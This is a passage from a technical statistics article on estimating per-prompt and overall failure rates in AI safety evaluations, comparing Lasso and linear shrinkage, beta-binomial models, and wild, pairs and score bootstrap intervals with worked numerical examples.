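½ Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − μ − α_i)² + λ Σ_i |α_i|.

The alternative is a squared penalty:

½ Σ_i Σ_t (y_it − μ − α_i)² + ½ κ Σ_i α_i².

The squared penalty gives the classical *random effects* model, which treats the item effects as draws from a normal distribution. In this model, κ is the ratio of the within-item variance to the between-item variance, here 0.033 / 0.0307 ≈ 1.07. Koenker started from the equivalence between the squared penalty and random effects, and replaced the squares with absolute values. The Lasso penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. L'Hour and colleagues interpret this penalty as a belief that most people have an effect of zero and a few differ from the rest.

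Both solutions depend only on d_i = ȳ_i − μ, the distance of an item's average ȳ_i from the common value. With the squared penalty, setting the derivative with respect to α_i to zero gives

α_i = d_i × T / (T + κ).

Every deviation is multiplied by the same factor, so this is *linear shrinkage*. In the example the factor is 5/6.07, or 0.823.

For the Lasso, suppose first that d_i is positive. Raising α_i slightly reduces the squared-error part at the rate T(d_i − α_i) and increases the penalty at the constant rate λ. The two rates are equal when α_i = d_i − λ/T. If d_i is smaller than λ/T, even the first small step away from zero costs more than it gains, so α_i stays at zero. Negative deviations work the same way:

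- if |d_i| ≤ λ/T, then α_i = 0;
- otherwise α_i is d_i moved toward zero by λ/T.

Statisticians call this rule *soft thresholding*. The table applies both methods to the running data, with λ/T = 0.1 for the Lasso.

| Failures in 5 trials | Prompts | Own average | Linear shrinkage | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 20% | 17.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 34.1% | 30% |
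| 3 | 2 | 60% | 50.6% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 67.1% | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 83.5% | 90% |
| Average over prompts | 100 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Linear shrinkage moves the most extreme estimates the furthest. The estimates for the two prompts that failed every trial drop by 16.5 points, while those for prompts with one failure drop by 2.3. The Lasso never moves an estimate by more than λ/T, which is 10 points here, so it changes the estimates for the worst prompts less than linear shrinkage does and those for prompts with one failure more.

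### The common value is not the failure rate

With the squared penalty, the best common value is the overall mean, 6.8%. With the Lasso it is only 1.9%.

Since μ carries no penalty, the residuals of the final fit must sum to zero. Otherwise a small change in μ would reduce the squared error without changing the penalty. An item's average residual is d_i if its effect is zero, and otherwise λ/T with the sign of d_i. Each of the 84 clean prompts therefore contributes −μ, and each of the 16 prompts with failures contributes 0.1. The sum is zero when 84μ = 1.6, so μ = 1.9%.

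A prompt that failed all five trials thus has the same influence on the common value as one that failed once. If all 16 had failed every trial, the failure rate would have been 16%, but the Lasso's common value would still have been 1.9%.

This common value is a well-known robust estimate of the centre of a distribution. Substituting the solution for α_i back into the objective leaves each item with a cost of

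- T d_i² / 2 if |d_i| ≤ λ/T;
- λ|d_i| − λ²/(2T) otherwise.

This is the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones. Its minimizer is close to the median when λ is small and equals the mean when λ is large. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves the equivalence for regressions with one penalized shift per observation, and credits earlier versions to Gannaz and Antoniadis. The same argument works for item averages when every item has the same number of trials.

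She and Owen wanted to keep outliers from distorting a regression. They found that the Lasso penalty wasn't robust enough, because it often missed the true outliers and flagged good observations when the covariates had unusual values. When an evaluator estimates a failure rate, however, the "outliers" are the prompts on which the model misbehaves, and reducing their influence removes much of what the evaluator set out to measure.

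The missing failures are in the item effects. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) shows that the unpenalized part of such a fit is an ordinary least-squares fit to the data minus the estimated effects. Without covariates, that makes μ the average of ȳ_i − α_i, so μ plus the average item effect is always the raw failure rate. In the example, 1.9% + 4.9% = 6.8%. The choice of penalty changes only how the total divides between the two parts:

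| λ/T | Common value | Average item effect | Prompts with a nonzero effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 16 |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 5 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 0% | 0 |

An evaluator should therefore report the average of the fitted item probabilities as the failure rate, not the common value from the Lasso fit, even if the software labels that value the intercept or the overall level.

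### The beta-binomial model

Linear shrinkage can also come from the *beta-binomial model*, which is made for counts. In this model, each item's failure probability is drawn from a *beta distribution*, a distribution on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Given that probability, the item's trials are independent.

The mean of the beta distribution is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. Matching these to the running data takes two steps. A correlation of 0.482 requires a + b = 1.07, and a mean of 0.068 then gives a = 0.073 and b = 1.00. With these values, the model predicts the following counts:

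| Failures in 5 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed prompts | 84 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected prompts | 85.0 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The fit is good, but it is weak evidence about probabilities very close to zero. Under the fitted distribution, half of all prompts would fail less than once in 10,000 trials, and five trials per prompt are too few to test that.

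After k failures in T trials, the updated distribution for an item is again a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + T − k. Its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + T).

The fitted beta distribution has the same effect as adding 1.07 trials to every prompt, with 0.073 failures among them. A prompt with no failures in five trials gets an estimated failure rate of 0.073/6.07 = 1.2%, and a prompt with five failures gets 5.073/6.07 = 83.5%. These equal the linear shrinkage estimates because a + b equals κ. Using the same data to fit the beta distribution and then to update it is a form of *empirical Bayes*. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, warn that intervals from this approach tend to be too short because they treat the fitted distribution as known.

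Analysts often fit the two parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this separately for each language model, using 57 mathematics problems. For the running data, maximum likelihood gives a = 0.081 and b = 1.06. The fitted distribution has a mean of 7.1% instead of 6.8%, although the updated estimates for the 100 prompts still average about 6.8%.

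### When shrinkage changes the answer

Linear shrinkage toward the grand mean multiplies each item's deviation from that mean by the same factor. With equal trials per item and no covariates, this leaves the aggregate failure rate unchanged because the deviations still sum to zero. More generally, any penalty on the item effects leaves the aggregate rate unchanged if the analyst estimates the common value without a penalty in the same least-squares fit.

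The last condition matters for the Lasso. If an analyst fixed the common value at 6.8% and soft-thresholded the deviations from it by 0.1, the estimates for the 84 clean prompts would rise to 6.8%, while those for the other 16 would each fall by 10 percentage points. The average estimate would be 10.9%, about 60% higher than the observed rate.

When the property holds, shrinkage can't make the aggregate rate more precise. The shrunken and raw estimates of the rate are equal in every possible data set, so they have the same true standard error. If a bootstrap built on the shrunken fit gives a different standard error for the rate, the difference comes from the bootstrap.

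Shrinkage also leaves the difference between two models unchanged if both ran every prompt equally often and each prompt has the same effect on both. It can change other slopes. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) simulated Lasso-penalized regressions and found good slope estimates when the individual effects were unrelated to the covariates, but large biases when they were related. When prompts have unequal numbers of trials, a penalized fit preserves the average over trials but not necessarily the average over prompts.

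Shrinkage also matters for summaries that aren't simple averages, such as the share of prompts that would fail at least once in ten trials. A prompt with failure probability p does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. There are several ways to apply this formula to the running data:

- Using the overall rate of 6.8% for every prompt gives 51%. This is far too high because most prompts almost never fail. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes the same error for the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts.
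- Using each prompt's own average gives 15.1%. This is too low to be plausible, since 16% of the prompts failed at least once in only five trials.
- Using the linear shrinkage estimates gives 24.4%. Treating all 84 clean prompts as having a 1.2% failure probability ignores the likelihood that most are much closer to zero and a few are well above it.
- Averaging the formula over the fitted beta distribution gives 18.9%.

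The last method uses the whole distribution of failure probabilities, so it avoids the errors of plugging in single values. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested it on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded trials per task. They fitted mixtures of beta distributions to five trials per task and predicted two summaries over up to 60 attempts, one based on all attempts succeeding and the other on at least one succeeding. Plugging in each task's own average gave mean errors of 12.9 to 14.8 percentage points across three collections of tasks. The beta mixtures reduced these to between 1.4 and 6.6 points.

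The mixtures' advantage came from extrapolating to more trials than were run. When there were at least as many trials as the summary required, direct estimators, which count combinations of observed trials, were more accurate than the mixtures in all six comparisons. The evaluator should therefore report the observed 16% as the share of prompts that fail at least once in five trials.

### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

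The analyst can choose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data that the fit hasn't used. The analyst leaves out one trial of every prompt, fits the model to the other four with a range of penalties, and predicts the left-out outcomes. After repeating this for each trial, the analyst keeps the penalty with the lowest average squared prediction error.

The running data show why some shrinkage helps. Averaged over all ways of leaving out a trial, prompts with no failures in the other four trials failed the remaining one 1.9% of the time. Those with one failure in four, an average of 25%, failed it only 16% of the time. The prediction errors are:

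| Method | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.0413 |
| Linear shrinkage, best κ (about 1.09) | 0.0395 |
| Lasso, best λ (about 0.44) | 0.0392 |
| 6.8% for every prompt | 0.0634 |

With all five trials, the best λ gives λ/T of about 0.09, close to the 0.1 used above. Shrinkage improves prediction only modestly because most of the error comes from the randomness of the missing trial, which no estimate can remove. The Lasso and linear shrinkage perform too similarly to favour either one.

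Abadie and Kasy found that linear shrinkage did best when few effects were exactly zero and the rest varied smoothly. When many effects were zero and the others were far from zero, it was better to keep large estimates unchanged and set small ones to zero. The Lasso did well in intermediate cases and was seldom far from the best. They also proved that, with many items and under mild conditions, cross-validation chooses a penalty that performs almost as well as the best possible one.

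"Best" here means the lowest squared error averaged over items. With 84 clean prompts out of 100, cross-validation may therefore choose a penalty that gives a large error for the most dangerous prompt and small improvements elsewhere. If one of the two prompts that failed every trial really does always fail, linear shrinkage underestimates its failure probability by 16.5 points. The criterion also doesn't account for the number of prompts above a threshold or the coverage of any interval. Every penalty in the fits above gives the same aggregate rate, 6.8%, so cross-validation can't improve that estimate.

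A penalty that works well for prediction can be too strong for an interval, because the interval must account for the bias that shrinkage adds. Lamarche and Parker (2020), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Penalized Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Data*, choose λ by cross-validation and then multiply it by 0.5/T to limit the bias in their slopes. This rule worked well in their simulations. With five trials (T = 5), the factor is 0.1, which would reduce the Lasso's threshold in the running example from about 9 percentage points to 0.9 and leave almost no shrinkage.

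## What has been proved about combining the wild bootstrap with shrinkage?

Lamarche and Parker (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2023) proved that the wild bootstrap can give valid intervals for the effect of a covariate after Lasso-type shrinkage of unit effects in Koenker's penalized quantile regression. The proof does not cover failure rates. It requires the number of observations per unit to grow faster than the number of units, and the shrinkage to diminish as the sample grows. In simulations with only five observations per unit, the intervals worked well for medians but often poorly for higher quantiles.

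### Quantile regression with shrunken effects

The τ-quantile of an outcome is the value that a share τ of outcomes fall below, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. Quantile regression estimates the τ-quantile by minimizing the sum of

ρ_τ(u) = τ × u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u < 0,

where u is the outcome minus the fitted value. With τ = 0.75, an outcome above the fitted value costs 0.75 per unit of distance, and one below it costs 0.25. Raising the fitted value slightly saves 0.75 for every outcome above it and adds 0.25 for every outcome below. The two balance when three times as many outcomes lie below as above, which is the 0.75 quantile.

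Lamarche and Parker use this loss in Koenker's model, where the τ-quantile of y_it is x_it β + α_i and the penalty is λ Σ_i |α_i|. They want an interval for the slope β. In one simulation with 100 units, five observations per unit and skewed errors, the unpenalized estimate of β at the 0.75 quantile was about 9% too low. Small penalties reduced both this bias and the total error.

The covariates in this model don't include a constant, so the penalty pulls the effects toward zero rather than toward a common value estimated from the data. In the running example, soft-thresholding the prompt averages toward zero by 10 points would lower all 16 nonzero averages by that amount, and the overall failure rate would fall from 6.8% to 5.2%. With an unpenalized common value, the overall rate would stay at 6.8%.

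### How the bootstrap rebuilds the data

Weights with mean 0 centre the rebuilt data correctly for averages, but quantiles need a different kind of centring. A share τ of the rebuilt errors has to be negative, or else the fitted value is not the τ-quantile of the rebuilt data. Lamarche and Parker therefore drop the sign of the residual û_it and let the weight w_it supply a new one:

y*_it = x_it β̂ + α̂_i + w_it × |û_it|,

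where the hats mark estimates from the original data. Their weights take two values:

- 2(1 − τ) with probability 1 − τ;
- −2τ with probability τ.

For the median, these are the Rademacher weights. For the 0.75 quantile, they are 0.5 with probability 25% and −1.5 with probability 75%, so a residual of 2 becomes 1 in a quarter of the draws and −3 in the rest. The paper's methods section swaps the two probabilities, but its simulation section has them right. The mistake makes no difference at the median, but at the 0.75 quantile it would make only 25% of the rebuilt errors negative, instead of 75%.

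The sizes of the weights matter too, because the precision of an estimated quantile depends on how densely the outcomes lie around it. If few outcomes are close to the median, small changes in the data can move it a long way. The usual formula for the standard error contains this density, which is hard to estimate well. In 2011, Feng, He and Hu found weights for unpenalized quantile regression that reproduce the density without an estimate of it. *Wild Residual Bootstrap Inference for Penalized Quantile Regression with Heteroscedastic Errors* (Wang, Van Keilegom and Maidman, 2018) extended the use of these weights to penalized quantile regression on data without repeated observations.

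These weights must make a share τ of the errors negative and stay away from zero. The positive weights must also contribute exactly 1/2 to the average of 1/w, and the negative weights exactly −1/2. Taking absolute values folds the residuals from both sides of zero onto one side, which doubles the density there, and the factor of 1/2 restores the original density on each side. The two-point weights meet the condition on 1/w because the positive weight contributes (1 − τ) × 1/(2(1 − τ)) = 1/2, and the negative weight contributes −1/2 in the same way.

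The analyst refits the penalized model to each rebuilt data set with the same λ and records the new slope, β*. For a 90% interval, let d_5 and d_95 be the 5th and 95th percentiles of β* − β̂. The interval runs from

β̂ − d_95 to β̂ − d_5.

Suppose the original slope is 2.0, and the middle 90% of the bootstrap slopes lie between 1.7 and 2.5. Then d_5 is −0.3, d_95 is 0.5, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.3. It extends further below 2.0 than above because the bootstrap slopes tend to overshoot the slope of 2.0 used to generate their data, so the original slope may also have overshot the true slope. The analyst can also use the standard deviation of the bootstrap slopes as a standard error, which is valid under a slightly stricter limit on the penalty.

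The theory allows choosing λ from the data once, but not again in every rebuilt data set. Lamarche and Parker tried choosing it again each time and found no significant change in performance.

### Why resampling whole units fails for the penalized slope

Lamarche and Parker argue heuristically that the pairs bootstrap, which many economists would use here, misrepresents the penalized slope. If unit i appears n_i times in a draw, the draw's penalty is λ Σ_i n_i |α_i|. The effects of units missing from the draw drop out of the penalty, while other effects count two or three times. The original estimate penalizes every effect once. The changing penalty can therefore move the slope far from the original estimate, especially when the effects are related to the covariate.

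The pairs bootstrap also has a problem with centring. Shrinkage biases the original fit, so the share of negative errors is no longer τ, and resampling units carries this offset into every draw. The wild bootstrap removes the offset because its weights make a share τ of the rebuilt errors negative, however biased the fit is.

Both problems come from the penalty, and Lamarche and Parker say that the pairs bootstrap works for the same model without one. Their criticism therefore doesn't apply to the pairs interval for a plain failure rate, which involves no penalty and whose bootstrap values average 6.8%, the same as the original rate. It also doesn't apply if the analyst shrinks the prompts' estimated rates by least squares in every draw, as long as each fit has an unpenalized common value, because shrinkage then leaves each draw's overall rate unchanged.

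### What the theorems require

The theorems describe what happens as both N and T grow without limit. An arrow in the table means the quantity must approach zero.

| Conclusion | Growth of N and T | Limit on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates approach the true values | log N / T → 0 | λ grows more slowly than T |
| The bootstrap distribution of the slope is valid | N² (log N)³ / T → 0 | λ grows more slowly than √(T log N) |
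| The same, from a sharper proof | N (log T)² / T → 0 | λ grows no faster than log T |

The units must be independent of each other, and so must the observations within a unit, although an extension allows some dependence over time. The covariate must vary within units. The outcomes must have a smooth density that is bounded above and stays above some positive minimum around the quantile.

T has to outgrow N because noise in the estimated unit effects can bias the slope. Adding units doesn't remove this bias, since each new unit's effect is also estimated from only T observations. In the sharper proof, the bound on the bias shrinks like (log T)/T, while the standard error shrinks like 1/√(NT). Their ratio is (log T) × √(N/T), whose square is the quantity in the last row. If that quantity doesn't approach zero, the interval can keep narrowing around the wrong value. A plain average of item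 results doesn't have this bias, so T doesn't have to outgrow N in that case.

With N = 100 and T = 5, as in the running example, the quantity in the second row is about 195,000 and the one in the third row is about 52. The theory requires both to be near zero. Reducing the third-row quantity even to 1 would take about 8,100 trials per prompt, and adding prompts would increase that quantity.

The intervals may still work at that size, because a limit theorem sets no minimum sample size and its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. In the simulations of Lamarche and Parker, the quantity in the third row was never below 5, yet many intervals covered the true value close to 90% of the time. Their application, which estimates how tariff cuts under the North American Free Trade Agreement affected wages, is much further from the limit. It uses 9.6 million workers in 84,266 combinations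 of industry and area, or about 114 workers per combination, and the quantity is about 16,600. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method on short panels, but evidence that it works on them has to come from simulations.

The theorem requires λ to grow so slowly that its influence disappears in the limit, where the slope has the same distribution as the unpenalized one. This lets Lamarche and Parker avoid assuming that most effects are zero or that the effects are unrelated to the covariate. But the theorem justifies the intervals only in a limit where shrinkage no longer makes a difference, while an evaluator with five trials per prompt would be shrinking because it makes a large difference.

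### How the intervals performed in simulations

Lamarche and Parker simulated 1,000 samples for each setting, with 400 bootstrap draws per sample, and counted how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true slope. With 1,000 samples, coverage figures near 90% have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The table shows results for normally distributed unit effects and errors that don't depend on the covariate. The skewed errors follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

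| Quantile and errors | N | T | Pairs, penalized | Wild, penalized | Wild, unpenalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, normal | 100 | 5 | 69.7% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Median, normal | 100 | 10 | 72.0% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| Median, normal | 200 | 10 | 65.0% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| 0.75, normal | 100 | 5 | 70.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.75, skewed | 100 | 5 | 69.0% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.75, skewed | 100 | 10 | 71.8% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
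| 0.75, skewed | 50 | 100 | 77.0% | 86.1% | 86.7% |

The pairs intervals in the first row cover only 69.7% of the time, even though the bootstrap slopes vary enough. When Lamarche and Parker used only the standard error from the same kind of draws and built a normal interval around the original slope, coverage rose to 95.1%. In some settings with 50 or 100 observations per unit, it reached 100%. The pairs draws therefore seem too spread out and centred in the wrong place.

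In the simulations, the wild bootstrap does well at the median even with five observations per unit. This is weak evidence about shrinkage, because the penalty was tiny. In this setting, any λ above 2.5 sets every effect to zero, and the simulations used only a tenth of the cross-validated λ, so the penalty could hardly exceed 0.25.

For a given slope, a penalty of 0.25 can't change a unit's effect. Without a penalty, the effect is the median of the unit's five outcomes after subtracting x_it β. Moving it toward zero takes it further from three outcomes and closer to two, which raises the loss by 0.5 times the distance moved. The penalty falls by at most 0.25 times that distance. The penalty can still influence the slope, and change the effects only through it. It is therefore not surprising that the penalized and unpenalized versions have nearly the same coverage in the first row.

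With ten observations per unit, the penalized version was clearly better at the median. Its coverage was 90.8% for 100 units and 92.5% for 200, against 86.8% and 85.7% without the penalty. A possible reason is that ten observations have no single middle value. Any number between the fifth and the sixth is a median, and even a tiny penalty selects the one nearest zero. The 0.75 quantile of ten observations is unique, and there the penalized version did no better, with 88.7% coverage against 90.0% for normal errors and 100 units. If this explanation is right, the advantage at the median has little to do with pooling information across units.

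The skewed errors at the 0.75 quantile are the hardest case in the table. With five observations per unit, using the bootstrap standard error with a normal interval raises coverage from 72.8% to 80.5%, which is still too low. Few outcomes lie near a high quantile of a distribution with a long upper tail, so five observations per unit provide little information about that quantile.

### Effects that are exactly zero

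The penalty in Lamarche and Parker's theorem becomes negligible as the sample grows, but an analyst may want an interval when shrinkage is still strong. Wang and colleagues proved a result that covers strong shrinkage in a simpler problem, with n observations and a fixed number of coefficients, some of which are exactly zero. Their λ may grow in proportion to √n, so shrinkage can bias an estimate by an amount comparable to its standard error, however large the sample.

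Chatterjee and Lahiri proved in 2010 that the residual bootstrap is inconsistent for the Lasso with squared error whenever at least one true coefficient is zero. Suppose a coefficient is truly zero and its estimate is 0.03. In the real data, the penalty pulls the estimate toward the true value. The bootstrap treats 0.03 as the true value, but the penalty still pulls estimates toward zero. The bootstrap estimates are therefore distributed differently around 0.03 than the original estimate is around zero. More data doesn't fix this, because the estimate's distance from zero shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

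Chatterjee and Lahiri's remedy, which Wang and colleagues adapted to quantiles, sets small estimates to exactly zero before rebuilding the data. The cutoff has to shrink as n grows, but more slowly than the noise, which is proportional to n^(−1/2), so a cutoff of n^(−1/3) works. With 1,000 observations, this cutoff is 0.10, and the noise for a coefficient on a standard scale is about 0.03. The estimate of a coefficient that is truly zero therefore nearly always falls below the cutoff, while the estimate of a coefficient of 0.5 nearly always stays above it. This makes the bootstrap distribution valid in large samples. In simulations with 100 observations for the median and 250 for the 0.7 quantile, the 95% intervals reached their intended coverage.

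The *adaptive Lasso* penalizes a coefficient more heavily if its unpenalized estimate is small. Wang and colleagues proved that it doesn't need the cutoff, because in large samples it almost always sets the coefficients whose true value is zero to exactly zero.

Neither guarantee is uniform, so no single sample size is large enough for every possible coefficient. The proofs assume that the smallest nonzero coefficient stays the same size as n grows. At any given n, the interval can be poor for coefficients about as large as the noise. Wang and colleagues cite work by Leeb, Pötscher and Schneider showing that no method can estimate the distribution of such shrinkage estimators uniformly well when the true values are close to zero.

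Many item effects in a safety evaluation probably fall into this range. For one prompt's effect, n is the number of trials of that prompt. With five trials, the cutoff n^(−1/3) is 0.58 and the noise n^(−1/2) is 0.45, so the cutoff is only slightly larger than the noise. In the running example, a prompt that fails 10% of the time is about 8 points above the Lasso's common value of 1.9%. That is no more than the typical error of a prompt's average, so five trials can't show whether its effect is zero. Lamarche and Parker avoid the problem for their slope by making the penalty fade. They also tried a version of their bootstrap with a cutoff, and it performed about the same.

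### Trials that depend on each other

All the weights so far are independent across trials, which is right if an item's trials are independent given its effect. The trials might not be independent if, for example, an agent keeps notes from one run to the next. Lamarche and Parker extended their theorem to dependent observations, but the random weights then have to match the dependence between observations, which the analyst seldom knows.

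*Partitioned Wild Bootstrap for Panel Data Quantile Regression* (Galvao, Lamarche and Parker, 2025) gives a more practical method. The method divides each unit's data into blocks of consecutive observations and draws one weight per block, so errors that are close in time stay correlated. The data determine the block length. The proof requires N (log T)⁴ / T to approach zero, which is stricter than the condition for independent observations.

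The simulations had 5 or 50 units with 200 or 400 observations each. In one setting with 50 units, 200 observations per unit and strong dependence, the new method's nominal 90% intervals for the median slope covered the true value 87.6% of the time. Intervals from a formula that ignores the dependence covered it 65.7% of the time. Giving each whole unit a single weight did about as well as the new method with 50 units, at 88.3%. With 5 units, its coverage fell to 74.6%, compared with 86.5% for the new method.

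Five trials per prompt are too few for this method because its proof requires the number of blocks per unit to grow. The proof also doesn't cover shrinkage. Galvao and colleagues conjecture that the method extends easily to penalized effects, but they don't prove this, and they expect important changes in the consistency result.

### Applying the results to safety evaluations

Suppose an evaluator runs each prompt several times with a safety instruction and several times without it, and a grader gives every response a harm score. The slope in these theorems is then the effect of the instruction on the median score, or on the 0.9 quantile. The covariate has to vary among the trials of the same prompt, as it does here. It doesn't vary when the evaluator compares two categories of prompts, because each prompt belongs to only one category.

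Without a covariate there is no slope, so the theorems provide no interval. Lamarche and Parker prove that the estimated effects approach their true values as T grows, but not that the bootstrap gives valid intervals for those effects or their average. Even if they had proved this for the average effect, the interval at τ = 0.5 would be for the average of the prompts' median scores, which generally differs from the average score.

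Such a proof would also suit the fixed-set target better than the population target, because the method treats the unit effects as fixed and draws a separate weight for every trial. Lamarche and Parker note that they did not consider effects drawn at random from a population.

Pass-or-fail outcomes violate the density condition because every outcome is exactly 0 or 1. In the running data, the estimated median without a penalty is 0 for the 95 prompts that failed at most twice and 1 for the other five. At least three of each prompt's five outcomes equal its median. Their residuals are zero, so they stay at the median whatever weights the analyst draws, and the other two outcomes can't change it. Every bootstrap data set therefore has the same 100 medians, and an interval for their average runs from 5% to 5%. But if the evaluator ran the prompts again, one of those with two failures could easily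 fail three times, and its median would then be 1.

Graded harm scores fit the theory better. Scores on a fine scale from 0 to 100 may have a roughly smooth density, while scores from 1 to 5 have many ties. Even a fine scale has a problem if most responses to a prompt score exactly 0, because the median is then 0 and most outcomes equal it. Safety evaluators also tend to care about the upper quantiles of scores that are mostly low with a few very high ones. This is close to the simulated case in which coverage was 72.8% with five observations per unit. Before relying on the method, an evaluator should simulate scores with the same skewness, ties and number of trials, and check the coverage.

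No published work seems to apply this method to AI evaluations. The economics index IDEAS lists three papers that cite Lamarche and Parker. Two develop other bootstraps for panel quantile regression, and the third studies income across generations. An index of economics research could easily miss a machine-learning paper, though.

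## What changes when outcomes are pass or fail and failures are rare?

The quantile theorems exclude pass-or-fail outcomes. But a failure rate is an average, so the wild bootstrap still gives a usable interval for the overall rate as long as a fair number of prompts fail. It breaks down in logistic regression, the standard model for pass-or-fail data. When no trial fails, both the wild bootstrap and the pairs bootstrap return an interval from 0% to 0%.

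### Outcomes that no trial could produce

A weight of −1 turns a trial's outcome into a value that is neither 0 nor 1. In the running example, where every prompt has a fitted value of 6.8%, a pass becomes 0.136 and a failure becomes −0.864.

Such values do not change the standard error of an average, and *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) proves that the wild bootstrap of a group average works in large samples. But how well it works here depends on the number of prompts that fail rather than the total number of prompts. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts pass every trial and one fails all five, for a failure rate of 1%. With one weight per prompt, nearly all the variation comes from the failing prompt's weight. About half of the rebuilt rates are close to 0% and the rest are close to 2%. The percentile interval runs from slightly below zero to about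 2.2%.

Logistic regression is harder to fit to impossible outcomes. It models the *odds* of failure, p/(1 − p), so a failure probability of 75% has odds of 3. Each effect in the model multiplies the odds, which keeps every fitted probability between 0 and 1. At the best fit, the predicted failures for each effect must add up to the observed failures. Suppose every prompt has its own effect, and the bootstrap draws a weight of −1 for a prompt that failed all five trials. That prompt's rebuilt outcomes then average −0.864. The model has no best fit because its predicted probability for that prompt would have to be negative.

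### Reweighting the scores instead of the outcomes

Kline and Santos (2010), in *A Score Based Approach to Wild Bootstrap Inference*, noticed that residuals affect a regression estimate only through its *score*. The score adds up how strongly each observation pulls the estimate up or down, and at the best fit these pulls cancel. In a logistic model, a trial's pull is x(y − p), where y is the outcome, p is the fitted probability and x is the covariate, or 1 for the common value. The *score bootstrap* puts the random weights on the pulls and never rebuilds an outcome:

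1. Fit the model once and record the pull of each trial.
2. Draw weights with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply the pulls by them. Trials in the same cluster share a weight.
3. Add up the reweighted pulls and divide by the curvature of the log-likelihood, which stays fixed. The result is the simulated shift in the estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

In a linear model, these shifts are identical to those of the ordinary wild bootstrap.

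In the running example, a logistic model with only a common value has a curvature of 500 × 0.068 × 0.932, and using one weight per prompt gives a standard error of 0.30 for the log odds. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to probabilities gives an interval from 3.9% to 11.7%. On the original scale, the interval is 6.8% ± 3.8 percentage points, or 3.0% to 10.6%. Both intervals use the same information, but the logistic one can't extend below zero and it extends further upward, as an interval for a small rate should.

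Kline and Santos tested the method on probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, with 20 observations per cluster. They drew 10,000 samples per setting and counted how often tests rejected a true hypothesis, which should happen 5% of the time. The table shows their results for a normally distributed covariate and Rademacher weights.

| Number of clusters | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
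|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with clustered standard errors | 32.6% | 16.7% | 10.4% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Same test with score bootstrap | 18.6% | 12.8% | 9.0% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Score test with score bootstrap | 8.1% | 7.9% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Pairs bootstrap of the usual test | none | 5.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The *score test* in the third row fits the model with the hypothesis imposed and measures how strongly the data depart from it. Imposing the hypothesis clearly helps when there are few clusters. With ten or more clusters, the pairs bootstrap was even more accurate, but with five, Kline and Santos could not always compute it because some resamples had no solution. It was also slow. On one data set with 20 clusters, 9,999 repetitions took about eight and a half hours, compared with 18 seconds for the bootstrapped score test.

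About half of the outcomes in these simulations were 1, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures. *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, by Canay, Santos and Shaikh, gives some theoretical support for using few clusters. Under conditions that include similar covariates across clusters, a studentized wild bootstrap test can reject too often, but only by a small amount that falls exponentially as clusters are added. A similar result holds for score bootstraps. *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) shows that flipping the signs of whole clusters' scores gives exactly the same two-sided p-values as the wild cluster bootstrap with the null hypothesis imposed, if both use the same signs. An analyst who needs these p-values can therefore use whichever method their software provides.

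### When every prompt has its own effect

The score bootstrap approximates the random variation of an estimate but does not correct its bias. Logistic regression estimates are biased when the model includes a separate effect for each prompt and each prompt has only a few trials.

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B once each on the same prompts. Only A fails on 30 prompts, and only B fails on 10. The logistic model lets B's odds of failure vary by prompt and assumes that A's odds are larger by the same factor, the *odds ratio*, on every prompt.

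Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, provide no information about the odds ratio, because setting both failure probabilities to 1 or to 0 fits them perfectly. Each of the other 40 prompts had exactly one failure, so its two fitted probabilities must add up to 1. Call A's probability q and B's 1 − q. All 40 prompts have the same q because each has the same total. A's predicted failures must also match the observed 30, so 40q = 30 and q = 0.75. A's odds are then 3 and B's are 1/3, which makes the odds ratio 9.

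The correct estimate is 3. If exactly one of the two models fails on a prompt, the odds that it was A are

[p_A × (1 − p_B)] / [p_B × (1 − p_A)],

and this is the odds ratio itself. The prompt's own effect cancels, however hard the prompt is. The 40 prompts are therefore like 40 tosses of one coin, and the estimate is 30/10 = 3. Statisticians call this *conditional* logistic regression, because it conditions on the number of failures per prompt.

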